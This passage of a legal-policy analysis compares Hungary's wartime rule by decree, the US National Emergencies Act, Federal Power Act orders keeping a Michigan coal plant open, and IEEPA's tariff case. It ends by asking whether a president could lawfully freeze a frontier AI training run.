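The government answered its critics in 2020 by pointing out that Parliament could withdraw the authorisation before the state of danger ended. The first state of danger later ended without anyone forcing the government to end it. Parliament could also repeal any individual emergency decree. In October 2024 a state secretary at the justice ministry told Parliament that the government was responsible for judging whether an emergency existed, while Parliament supervised it politically and the Constitutional Court supervised it constitutionally. Horváth agrees that the government followed the formal procedure.

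Parliament was a weak check because the governing parties held two-thirds of the seats. The members who could have withdrawn the authorisation also kept the government in office, and they approved every extension it requested. Later constitutional amendments required parliamentary authorisation before a decree could override an act of Parliament, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee considered this safeguard largely illusory for the same reason. By October 2025, extending the state of danger required a two-thirds majority, which the government had.

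The end of the first emergency is better evidence for the government, because critics of the Authorisation Act had feared it would never end. But it proves less than it seems to, because the rules then in force let the government bring the powers back by its own decision, and it did so in November. A government loses little by giving up powers it can take back at any time. A better test is whether it gives up powers it might not be able to recover, which Orbán's government never did.

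Horváth described the Constitutional Court's approach to emergency measures as consistently restrained and noted that the governing majority had elected all the Court's members. He thought it unrealistic to expect the Court to challenge the repeated extensions.

Decree 15/2026 was a harder test for the Constitutional Court because it interfered with the courts themselves. The National Judicial Council, a body of judges that helps run the courts, filed a complaint on 17 February. Five weeks later, the Constitutional Court asked the justice minister for a response. On 5 May, more than three weeks after Orbán lost the election, the Court annulled the provisions that closed the courts to the municipalities, retroactive to the day they took effect.

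The municipalities won, but on a narrow ground. Alkotmánybíróság's *2/2026. (V. 12.) AB határozat* (2026) rests only on the government's failure to let the National Judicial Council comment on the draft. Justice Balázs Schanda stressed in a separate opinion that the Court had examined nothing else. The Court did not consider whether the decree had anything to do with the war, or whether a government may end a lawsuit against itself. The judges in the tax case had raised both points, but the Court closed their application without addressing them because the rules they complained about no longer existed.

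The narrow ground has some value because it establishes that an emergency does not automatically cancel the duty to consult. But the Court relied partly on the fact that the decree listed the acts it departed from and left out the act on the organisation of the courts. A future government could conclude that it only needs to add that act to the list to avoid consulting.

### The election and the end of the emergency

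The state of danger ended because voters changed the government. Kádár had told Telex that Orbán's government could not postpone the election, although it could use decrees to change electoral rules or restrict assemblies. On 12 April 2026 the opposition Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*.

Eight days later Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger from 13 May to 31 May. XpatLoop's *Extension of Wartime State of Emergency in Hungary Requested by Magyar* (2026) quotes him as saying that at least 160 legal provisions depended on it. Without an extension, they would lapse before his government had time to replace them. Magyar had no obvious interest in defending Orbán's decrees, so his request is good evidence that rule by decree had become hard to end. Farmers had relied on supposedly temporary decrees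 to postpone loan repayments, and households had budgeted around the mortgage rates that decrees had capped.

The extension did not happen. Instead, at its first sitting on 9 May, the new Parliament passed Act XIV of 2026, which turned many of the decrees into ordinary law. The act is easily mistaken for the previous Parliament's work, because the records of the Országgyűlés, Hungary's parliament, show that the previous members debated a bill with the same title in May 2025. Magyar Közlöny (2026), the official gazette, confirms that the new Parliament passed the act. It gives 9 May 2026 as the date of adoption, and the same issue contains the resolutions electing the new Speaker and the new prime minister.

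Márton Mellethei-Barna, a Tisza member, proposed the bill to keep Orbán's decrees. According to a news agency report in XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026), the new Parliament passed it by 190 votes to six, outside the standard parliamentary procedure. Tisza had 141 seats, so at least 49 of the votes in favour came from other parties.

The act fills about 45 pages of the gazette. The official reasons, which the gazette published two days later in *Indokolások Tára* (2026), go through it section by section. Some of what it kept was plainly meant to spare people a sudden loss:

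- Interest on many variable-rate mortgages stays tied to a reference rate no higher than that of 27 October 2021.
- Farmers whom frost or drought had hit, and pig breeders, may postpone loan repayments until 30 November 2026. Farms that had to kill their animals because of foot-and-mouth disease have until 30 June 2027.
- Capped fuel prices continue, as do limits on what shops may add to the wholesale price of certain foods and toiletries.

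Other provisions had little to do with a soft landing. The act kept special taxes on banks and energy suppliers, and a tax exemption for fruit brandy that businesses give as gifts. Police kept the power to close a shop or club for up to three months during criminal proceedings over certain offences committed there. The act also made permanent the transfer of juvenile correctional institutions from the child protection authorities to the prison service. The government had ordered this transfer in December 2025 by a decree on "immediate measures", and five months later it was part of the ordinary law on child protection. A prison officer now heads each institution.

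Parliament did not keep every rule made by decree. For example, Deloitte's *Emergency decrees* notes that a simplified procedure for reporting local business tax advances lapsed. It also notes that the act labels some rules as transitional but gives no end date for many others, which a later Parliament might repeal or leave in place.

The official explanation of the act does not mention the municipal lawsuits either. In its decision of 5 May, the Constitutional Court had required the legislature to decide by the end of the emergency what would happen to any cases that courts had already closed under Decree 15/2026. The act did exempt municipalities from the solidarity contribution if they owed no more than 50 million forints, but a city that owed billions did not qualify.

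The state of danger lapsed at the end of 13 May, ending six years of emergency legislation, and the act took effect the next day. *Hungary's Orbán-era wartime state of emergency ended, PM Péter Magyar says* (Horvath and Blackburn, 2026) reports that Magyar announced the end of rule by decree and described it as a return to normality. It was in one important respect, because the government can no longer change these rules overnight and anyone who wants to amend them has to do so in Parliament. But Parliament passed the act in a hurry because the deadline was four days away, and its members had almost no time to consider whether each rule deserved to survive.

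In July 2026, the new majority amended the constitution to restore the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and its right to elect its own president. The amendment also brought back an age limit of 70, which removed four judges. Wahl's account of the amendment mentions no change to the state of danger. Tisza, like Orbán's party before it, has the two-thirds majority needed to extend a state of danger.

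A separate emergency regime has also outlasted the change of government. In 2016 Hungary introduced a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which allows officials to remove asylum seekers across the border fence without examining their cases individually. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that Magyar's government extended it from 7 September 2026, when it was due to expire, to the end of the year. Magyar said, much as he had in April, that his government needed more time to negotiate and write the ordinary law that would replace it.

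## Fifty years of the US National Emergencies Act

Orbán's government needed a vote in Parliament every 180 days to extend its state of danger, and it always won. Under the National Emergencies Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 14 September 1976, an American president can extend a national emergency without a vote by publishing a notice once a year. Congress has to act only if it wants the emergency to end. Congress could accept this in 1976 because it had also kept an easy way to end an emergency, but it lost that power in 1983.

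### Forty years of emergency

In 1973 a special Senate committee led by Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican, reported that the national emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in March 1933, when he closed the banks, was still in force. Harry Truman had declared another during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon two more, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971.

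The committee also counted 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers in an emergency. Most were unused, but a president could often invoke one under an old declaration about something else. Truman's Korean War declaration still gave presidents powers during the Vietnam War. Congress had granted these powers piecemeal over several decades, usually in a hurry, and had rarely given them an end date.

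The remedy was mostly procedural. The act set the powers that rested on the old declarations to expire in two years. According to *National Emergency Powers*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, it also repealed or changed some of the standby powers, and required presidents to declare an emergency formally and specify which powers they meant to use. But Congress didn't define a national emergency. The Harvard environmental lawyer Kranz (2026) points out in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court* that the act doesn't require any particular findings before a declaration or provide for judicial review.

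### From declaration to renewal

Before using one of these standby powers, a president must declare a national emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. These requirements are in the text of the Act reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

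The president must then name the laws that he or his officials will use, because the declaration only activates powers that other statutes grant. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, has found 150 such statutes. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one of the more obscure, which lets a president waive rules on dumping garbage at sea. Many of these statutes set their own conditions, which judges can enforce even though the act itself sets none.

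An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. The U.S. Code requires the president to publish a renewal notice in the Federal Register and send it to Congress within the ninety days before that date. The notice doesn't have to contain new evidence, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. The president can also end an emergency at any time.

The act provides that each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency no later than six months after its declaration, and again in every six-month period that follows. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* reads this as suggesting a vote every six months, but in practice the House and Senate have treated the vote as optional. If a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, it can go through a fast procedure, in which a committee has 15 days to report it and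 the full house votes within three days after that. If no member introduces one, no vote takes place. Neither house voted on ending an emergency until 2019.

This has a practical excuse. With some 47 emergencies in force, following the Act literally would require each house to consider about 94 of these votes a year, most of them on sanctions that few members want to lift. But the House has also avoided votes that its members did want. In March 2025 its majority adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against certain tariff emergencies, so the 15 days could not pass.

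### How Congress lost its veto

As passed in 1976, the act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both houses and doesn't go to the president. *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, testimony from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes this as part of a bargain in which Congress delegated powers to the president but kept the ability to end their use at any time.

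The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court undermined that provision in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration authorities had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, to stay in the country. The House of Representatives overruled them by its own vote, as a statute then allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. The same reasoning applied to the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

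Congress now needs two-thirds of the members voting in each house to override a veto and end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives can block the override. Kranz quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who called the result "a one-way ratchet" that moves power from Congress to the president.

President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion to build a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion. On 15 February 2019 he declared a national emergency, which let him spend military construction money on the wall as well. "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster," he told reporters. He was arguing from speed, but the delay he wanted to avoid was Congress's refusal to give him the full amount.

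The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans voting in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On 26 March the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the 286 needed for a two-thirds majority, so the Senate did not vote on that override. Congress tried again six months later, as the act allows. The Senate passed a new resolution by 54 to 41 and the House by 236 to 174, and Trump vetoed that as well. In October the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override, seven votes short of the 60 it needed.

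Under the original act, the emergency would have ended on 14 March 2019, less than a month after it began. This is the clearest evidence that *Chadha* mattered, although some members may have voted against the president only because they knew he would win anyway. The emergency lasted until 20 January 2021, when President Joe Biden took office and revoked it. As in Hungary, it took an election to end an emergency that the legislature could not end. Trump won the next election and reinstated the emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

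Congress has ended only one emergency, the one over COVID-19, and has never ended one over a president's veto. In early 2023 the House passed the COVID-19 resolution by 229 to 197 and the Senate by 68 to 23. The House vote was well below two-thirds, so Biden could have kept the emergency in place with a veto. He disliked the resolution but signed it on 10 April, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

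### Sanctions emergencies and domestic emergencies

The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies declared between November 1979 and 24 June 2026. Based on the status it gives for each, 47 were clearly in force on that date because a president had declared or renewed them within the previous year. Another 34 had ended. The list shows neither a formal end nor a current renewal for the other ten, so counts of active emergencies differ slightly depending on how people treat them. The Preamble, for example, counted 48. In 2019, the Federation of American Scientists reported 34 active emergencies.

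The yearly time limit does work when a president has lost interest in an emergency. Barack Obama declared an emergency over swine flu in October 2009, and the list shows no renewal or revocation, so it presumably lapsed a year later. This is an improvement on 1973, when an emergency could continue just because everyone had forgotten it. However, the limit does not end an emergency that a president wants to keep or that officials renew out of habit.

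The oldest emergency still in force is the one Jimmy Carter declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. He used it to freeze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) renewed the emergency on 3 November for a 48th year, on the grounds that "our relations with Iran have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out the agreements of 1981. A separate emergency over Iran dates from 1995. According to the Brennan Center's list, it technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late.

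Defenders of the system say that most of these renewals are harmless, and the list largely supports this. Of the 47 emergencies in force in June 2026, 42 rest on IEEPA, the 1977 act on dealings with foreign parties. Most of those freeze the property of particular foreigners, such as people involved in the conflict in South Sudan. "National emergency" is a strange name for such a measure, but Congress chose that form, and ending one would unfreeze the property of people whom hardly anyone in Washington wants to help. Even a 2019 Senate bill to strengthen Congress's control over emergencies exempted those under IEEPA, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

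The weakness in this defence is that a president can put an old emergency to new uses without declaring a new one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, amended an emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. The emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also still in force, and in 2017 Trump expanded it so that the Air Force, which was short of pilots, could recall retired ones. IEEPA is also no longer used only for sanctions. Trump based tariffs on it in 2025, which led to a Supreme Court case.

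Presidents used to declare domestic emergencies rarely. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rely on IEEPA. She oversaw the Brennan Center's study of these powers and is a prominent critic of how presidents use them. All five declarations responded to sudden events and at least arguably required immediate action. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for instance, Bush suspended a law on builders' wages in the affected area and restored it within two months. In Goitein's view, the border wall declaration broke with this restraint because nothing sudden had happened at the border.

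A Democratic president also stretched a domestic emergency. In 2022 the Biden administration used the COVID-19 emergency to justify canceling about $430 billion of student debt. The Supreme Court struck down the plan in June 2023, ruling that the student loan statute did not authorize it. The justices did not have to decide whether there was still an emergency.

Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. A New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that they declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025. The Brennan Center lists eleven from the first seventeen months of Trump's second term. Several concern tariffs or sanctions, but two of those he declared on his first day in office, on the southern border and on energy, are mainly domestic.

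### The energy emergency

Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, citing high prices and an inadequate supply, which he called an "active threat to the American people". He expected the problem to get much worse because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". That phrase presumably includes AI data centres, which use a lot of electricity. In August 2023 Biden had declared an emergency to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Trump's energy emergency was more likely to help American companies build AI faster.

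The declaration required federal agencies to identify any emergency powers that could speed up energy production and project approvals. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for environmental review. Kranz says the department applied them to uranium mining, oil transport and coal extraction. Trump renewed the emergency on 12 January 2026, and in April 2026 he relied on it for five decisions under the Defense Production Act.

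His definition of energy covers fossil fuels, nuclear power, hydropower and several other sources, but leaves out wind, solar and electricity storage. A government that feared a shortage would normally want power from any source. In the declaration he also objected to an "intermittent" supply, which could explain why he left out wind and solar, since they depend on the weather. It doesn't explain why he left out storage, which makes an intermittent supply steadier. The choice of sources looks more like the president's energy policy than a response to a shortage.

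In February 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to end the energy emergency by 52 votes to 47. The resolution would also have failed under the 1976 rules, before *Chadha* struck down the legislative veto. Even with that veto, Congress would probably have ended few emergencies declared by a president whose party controlled either house.

### Seven orders for one power plant

The most forceful use of emergency power over energy came under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 law that lets the Department of Energy order a power plant to run during a war or when the Secretary of Energy decides that an emergency exists. Kranz explains that a presidential declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for using this power, though the department has cited Trump's declaration in its orders. The yearly renewals and six-monthly reviews of the National Emergencies Act therefore don't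 apply to the orders. The main time limit is the length of each order, which the department has set at up to 90 days.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, can produce 1,420 megawatts. Its owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant, and the closure was scheduled for 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, the department ordered the plant to stay open because of a regional electricity shortage, which the department expected to be worst that summer.

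In August 2025 the department issued a second order, arguing that high demand would last beyond the summer. It also relied on its own forecast of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI", and expected the emergency to continue in the near term and probably "in subsequent years". A third order followed in November for much the same reasons. By January 2026 the department had also issued orders for two oil and gas units in Pennsylvania and for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. The coal plants under orders had a combined capacity of more than 3.5 gigawatts. A later order for a coal unit in Orlando, Florida, cited possible growth in demand, mainly from data centres, but noted that the region was at "normal risk".

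These forecasts may well be right. Data centres use more electricity every year, power stations take years to build, and a blackout in a heatwave can kill people. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (January 2026) defended the second Campbell order as a response to a shortage of both electricity and generating capacity. But a shortage that officials expect to last for years is a planning problem, because it leaves time for utilities to build and for legislatures to pass laws. A 90-day limit on each order means little if the reason for the order will outlast it. The department once took this view itself. Its 1981 rules, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, allowed a utility to seek help in an unexpected shortage but told it to "solve long-term problems itself".

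Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the first order in the federal appeals court in Washington. At the May 2026 hearing, the trade publication Utility Dive reported, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what stopped section 202(c) from being "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary". The government's lawyer replied that substantial evidence must support every order, but conceded that limits were hard to state "because the statute is open-ended".

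The court ruled 3–0 against the department on 11 September 2026. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) describes the decision as the first defeat for this series of orders. Pillard's opinion for the D.C. Circuit, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), begins with the wording of the statute, which lists a "sudden increase" in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating facilities, fuel or water, and "other causes". But the judges read the whole provision as covering only a risk of a substantial shortfall that requires immediate action.

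The judges then looked at the neighbouring provisions. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan their supply together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets a federal commission compel a company to supply power, but only if a state or a utility asks. Section 202(c) comes after both and requires no request, so the judges concluded that Congress meant it as a last resort. For almost a century, moreover, the states had decided which power plants to build and close, and the federal government had used section 202(c) for short crises such as extreme weather.

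An order is therefore lawful only if the danger requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. Campbell did not meet that test, because Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had both reviewed and approved the plan to close it after finding that new sources would more than replace the lost power. The judges warned that, on its reading, the department could pick the power plants it preferred in any state and order them to run.

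The court could reach this result because section 202(c) specifies the kind of emergency it covers. Nobody could have brought the same case against the president's declaration of an energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act, because that act does not define an emergency. This difference matters to anyone drafting an emergency power over AI. If a statute requires, for example, evidence that a model has escaped its developer's control, a court can check for that evidence, but it has nothing to check if the statute requires only an "emergency".

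But the judgment came almost sixteen months after the first order, and more than a year after that order had expired. By then the department was on its sixth order, and it issued a seventh on 13 November 2026. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the environmental groups were "evaluating all legal options", and that Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million on keeping the plant open, which it wants its customers to pay.

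The court annulled only the first order, so the department can still try to defend the later ones with its forecasts for data centres. That defence would be hard to make under the court's reasoning, because growth over several years is what the states plan for. But if a new challenge took as long as the first, the judgment would come in about March 2028, and the department could issue another five orders before then.

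## Emergency economic powers over trade, chips and cloud computing

Michigan won its case over the Campbell plant because the Federal Power Act specifies what kind of emergency justifies an order. IEEPA, on which most current national emergencies rest, also specifies the kind of emergency it covers. A president can use it against chips, cloud contracts and software without asking Congress, so it is an obvious basis for an emergency order about AI. In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited its use for tariffs but left open most of the questions that matter for AI.

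### What a president may block

The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the president to declare a national emergency before using its powers. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

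The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The usual result is a freeze, in which the owner keeps the property but cannot use or sell it. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, but can block it during an investigation, before officials have established anything.

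Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed sum. Wilful violators risk a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The law also protects anyone who obeys an order in good faith from being sued for doing so. A cloud company ordered to cut off a customer would therefore risk heavy government penalties if it refused, with little risk of a successful lawsuit from the customer if it complied.

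In 1988 Congress added an exemption to IEEPA known as the Berman Amendment. It bars the president from using the law to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. A later amendment extended the exemption to every format, and its examples now include films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds. The exemption doesn't protect exports that certain national security controls already cover.

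The main test of the exemption for a digital service came in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, such as hosting, and not the videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban, partly because the exemption also rules out indirect restrictions. President Biden withdrew the ban in 2021. Congress passed its own law against TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

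### The tariff case

In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put a 25 per cent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most goods from China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. In April he declared another emergency over trade deficits and imposed a tariff of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. He then changed the rates repeatedly. Within about a week in April, the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34 to 84 to 125 per cent, which brought the total on most of them to 145 per cent.

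No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. Two American makers of educational toys sued on 22 April 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and other small businesses and twelve states brought a separate case. Three lower courts ruled against the tariffs that year, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The opinion focuses on two words that stand 16 words apart in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids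 taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

Roberts also relied on the major-questions doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. Vague wording in a statute is not enough. The government wanted an exception for emergency statutes, whose purpose is to give the president room to act. Roberts refused, partly because leaders can use emergencies as a pretext for taking over Congress's powers.

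Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on this point. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to show it. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the key provision, which combine into 99 possible actions. She observed that none of the 98 actions not in dispute raises revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. By his count, six of the nine justices would not apply it there. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) also describes the doctrine as looking more tenuous after the ruling.

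The justices did not decide whether drug smuggling and long-standing trade deficits were emergencies, a question the government maintained no court could review. The majority also didn't need to address the businesses' argument that the tariffs did not deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The ruling therefore limits what a president may do after declaring an emergency but does little to restrict the declaration itself.

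### Refunds and replacement tariffs

When the court ruled, the drug tariffs had been in force for about a year and the worldwide tariffs for more than ten months. The government owed $166 billion to over 330,000 importers (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*) and had repaid more than $115 billion by August.

The rest has been harder to recover. In March Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff cases, held that he could order refunds for every importer, including those that had not sued. The government told the appeals court in November that such an order is unlawful, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. Many of the importers still waiting are small businesses that had trouble with the claims system or could not afford a lawyer. Eaton's court has allowed a class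 action on their behalf, and the government has until 9 December to respond to a request for automatic refunds. Shoppers who paid higher prices have no claim to refunds.

Trump turned to other trade laws straight after the ruling. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a temporary tariff of up to 15 per cent to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits, and he used it to impose 10 per cent worldwide. Wiseman (2026) explains in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that these tariffs could last only 150 days unless Congress extended them, which looked unlikely before the November elections. They expired in July. James (2026) reports in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* that the trade court also ruled them unlawful, and that importers filed a class action on 2 December over more than $31 billion.

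On 24 July, the day the temporary tariffs ran out, the administration began charging tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 trading partners under Section 301 of the same act. Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) puts these partners' share of American imports at about 99.4 per cent and concludes that the new tariffs preserve much of the old programme's economic effect. The administration's official reason for the tariffs is now that these economies fail to keep out goods made with forced labour.

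Kavanaugh had predicted this in his dissent, where he listed five other statutes and wrote that the ruling was unlikely to restrict presidential tariffs much. He was largely right about the result, but the president did have to follow a different procedure. Under IEEPA, Trump had raised a tariff rate by 41 percentage points overnight. Section 301 requires an investigation, consultation and published findings. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), officials consulted more than 45 governments, received over 1,600 written comments and held three days of public hearings.

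The new procedure also gives courts a record against which to test the administration's claim that the tariffs are about forced labour. It is fair to doubt that claim, because the 60 investigations ended in nearly uniform tariffs. News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026) reports that a spice importer and a watch importer have challenged the tariffs on the ground that the administration never properly established the forced labour cases.

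### Emergency orders on technology and cloud customers

IEEPA has shaped the trade in computing equipment for decades. When the main export-control law lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the export rules in force. That emergency remained their legal basis until 2018, when Congress passed the permanent law that today's chip controls are based on.

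Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, declares an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The Commerce Department may block a purchase or use of such technology if an adversary controls the supplier and the deal poses an undue risk. Many people thought the order's target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In 2024 the department used this authority to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from the American market, and in January 2025 it issued a rule to keep Chinese and Russian software out of internet-connected cars.

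In June 2026, the Harvard Law Review considered whether the order could also justify cutting off foreigners' access to an American AI model. It found the order poorly suited to this, because the government designed it to deal with technology coming into the country. The order would be much better suited to banning American companies from using a Chinese model, such as the one Hugging Face's defenders relied on in July.

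Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term, under the emergency Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. Hackers abroad were renting American servers under false names and abandoning them before investigators arrived. The order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and to allow restrictions on particular customers or countries.

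The order needed regulations to take effect, and the department did not propose full ones until January 2024. By then Biden's AI order had added that cloud companies would also have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The department still had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked Biden's AI order. This removed the basis for the reports on training but left Order 13984 in place.

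Identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power are among the milder things a government could do about AI, and they would help it find a dangerous training run. Yet four years after the order, no cloud company had to run these checks because of it. An emergency declaration lets a president act without Congress, but officials still have to write rules on which companies must check whom, and how. A freeze on one company would be much quicker because it needs no such rules.

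### Could a president freeze a training run?

Suppose an American company is training a frontier model in a data centre in Texas, and the president becomes convinced that the finished model will be dangerous. He declares an emergency under IEEPA and orders the company to stop while officials investigate.

IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and the danger in this example comes from Texas. A president's lawyers would probably point instead to the risk that foreign spies could steal the model weights or foreign hackers could use the model against American power stations. Both risks are real, and Biden's AI order relied on a similar link to foreign hacking. The company could reply that the president may act only to "deal with" the foreign threat, and that the way to deal with spies is better security. The trade court accepted a related argument against the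 drug tariffs in 2025, but the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds. The president would probably meet the foreign-threat requirement with classified evidence of a foreign plot, which the government may show to a judge without showing it to the company.

It is harder to say whether a foreigner has an interest in the property that the order would freeze. The government's best argument is that "any" interest is enough. The Treasury's sanctions rules define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and count contracts and services as property. Large AI laboratories sell to customers worldwide and raise money abroad. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi were among the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. The statute does not require the foreigner to be hostile or connected to the threat. On this view, the president can reach almost every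 large laboratory, and may also be able to reach a small one that rents servers from a company with foreign lenders.

A 2002 federal appeals court ruling supports the government. In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while it investigated the charity's suspected links to terrorism. The charity objected that it was an American corporation and owned its own money. The court upheld the freeze because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that an American corporation legally owned.

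But that charity existed to send money abroad, and a laboratory does not hold its chips for the benefit of its foreign customers. A customer in Germany who pays for access to last year's model has a contract for that access and no obvious claim on the next model. A shareholder owns part of the company, which is different from owning its machines. The Treasury's practice supports this distinction. When it sanctions people, it automatically freezes a company's property only if they own at least half of the company. The government could answer that this threshold is a policy and that the statute would allow a lower one. Still, if one foreign customer were enough, Congress's limit would exclude hardly any large business in America, and judges are usually reluctant to read a limit so that it has no effect.

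The narrower argument seems better for an order that freezes the whole training run. The government's position is much stronger if the order targets the foreign connections themselves. A president could stop the company from taking new money from Abu Dhabi, or from importing more chips from Taiwan, since even Kagan's opinion treats import quotas as allowed under IEEPA. Such an order would not switch off chips the company already had, but it could limit the size of its next run.

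The Berman Amendment would probably not protect the training run either, since it covers imports and exports of information, and a company that trains a model in Texas is not exporting anything yet. The company could argue that a freeze indirectly restricts the later export of the model, much as the ban on hosting TikTok restricted its videos. That argument is weak because TikTok's videos already existed and people were watching them.

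The exemption matters more if the government relies on foreign customers to bring the laboratory under the statute. Those customers mostly buy text, images and computer code, which look much like informational materials. According to the Harvard Law Review, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 against the order to Anthropic argue that models and their outputs are informational materials. The government would answer that a model is a working tool, however it is stored. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction in free speech law, where they expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. The government could also try to add model weights to the export-control list and then argue that the exemption no longer covers them. The Biden administration created an export-control category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that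 rule in May 2025.

The tariff ruling helps the laboratory less than it might seem, because a freeze is not a tax and IEEPA includes the words "block" and "prohibit". Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the trade court has upheld another of Trump's uses of IEEPA, to end the duty-free treatment of low-value parcels. Roberts also wrote that the Court was not setting out the full limits of the power to regulate imports.

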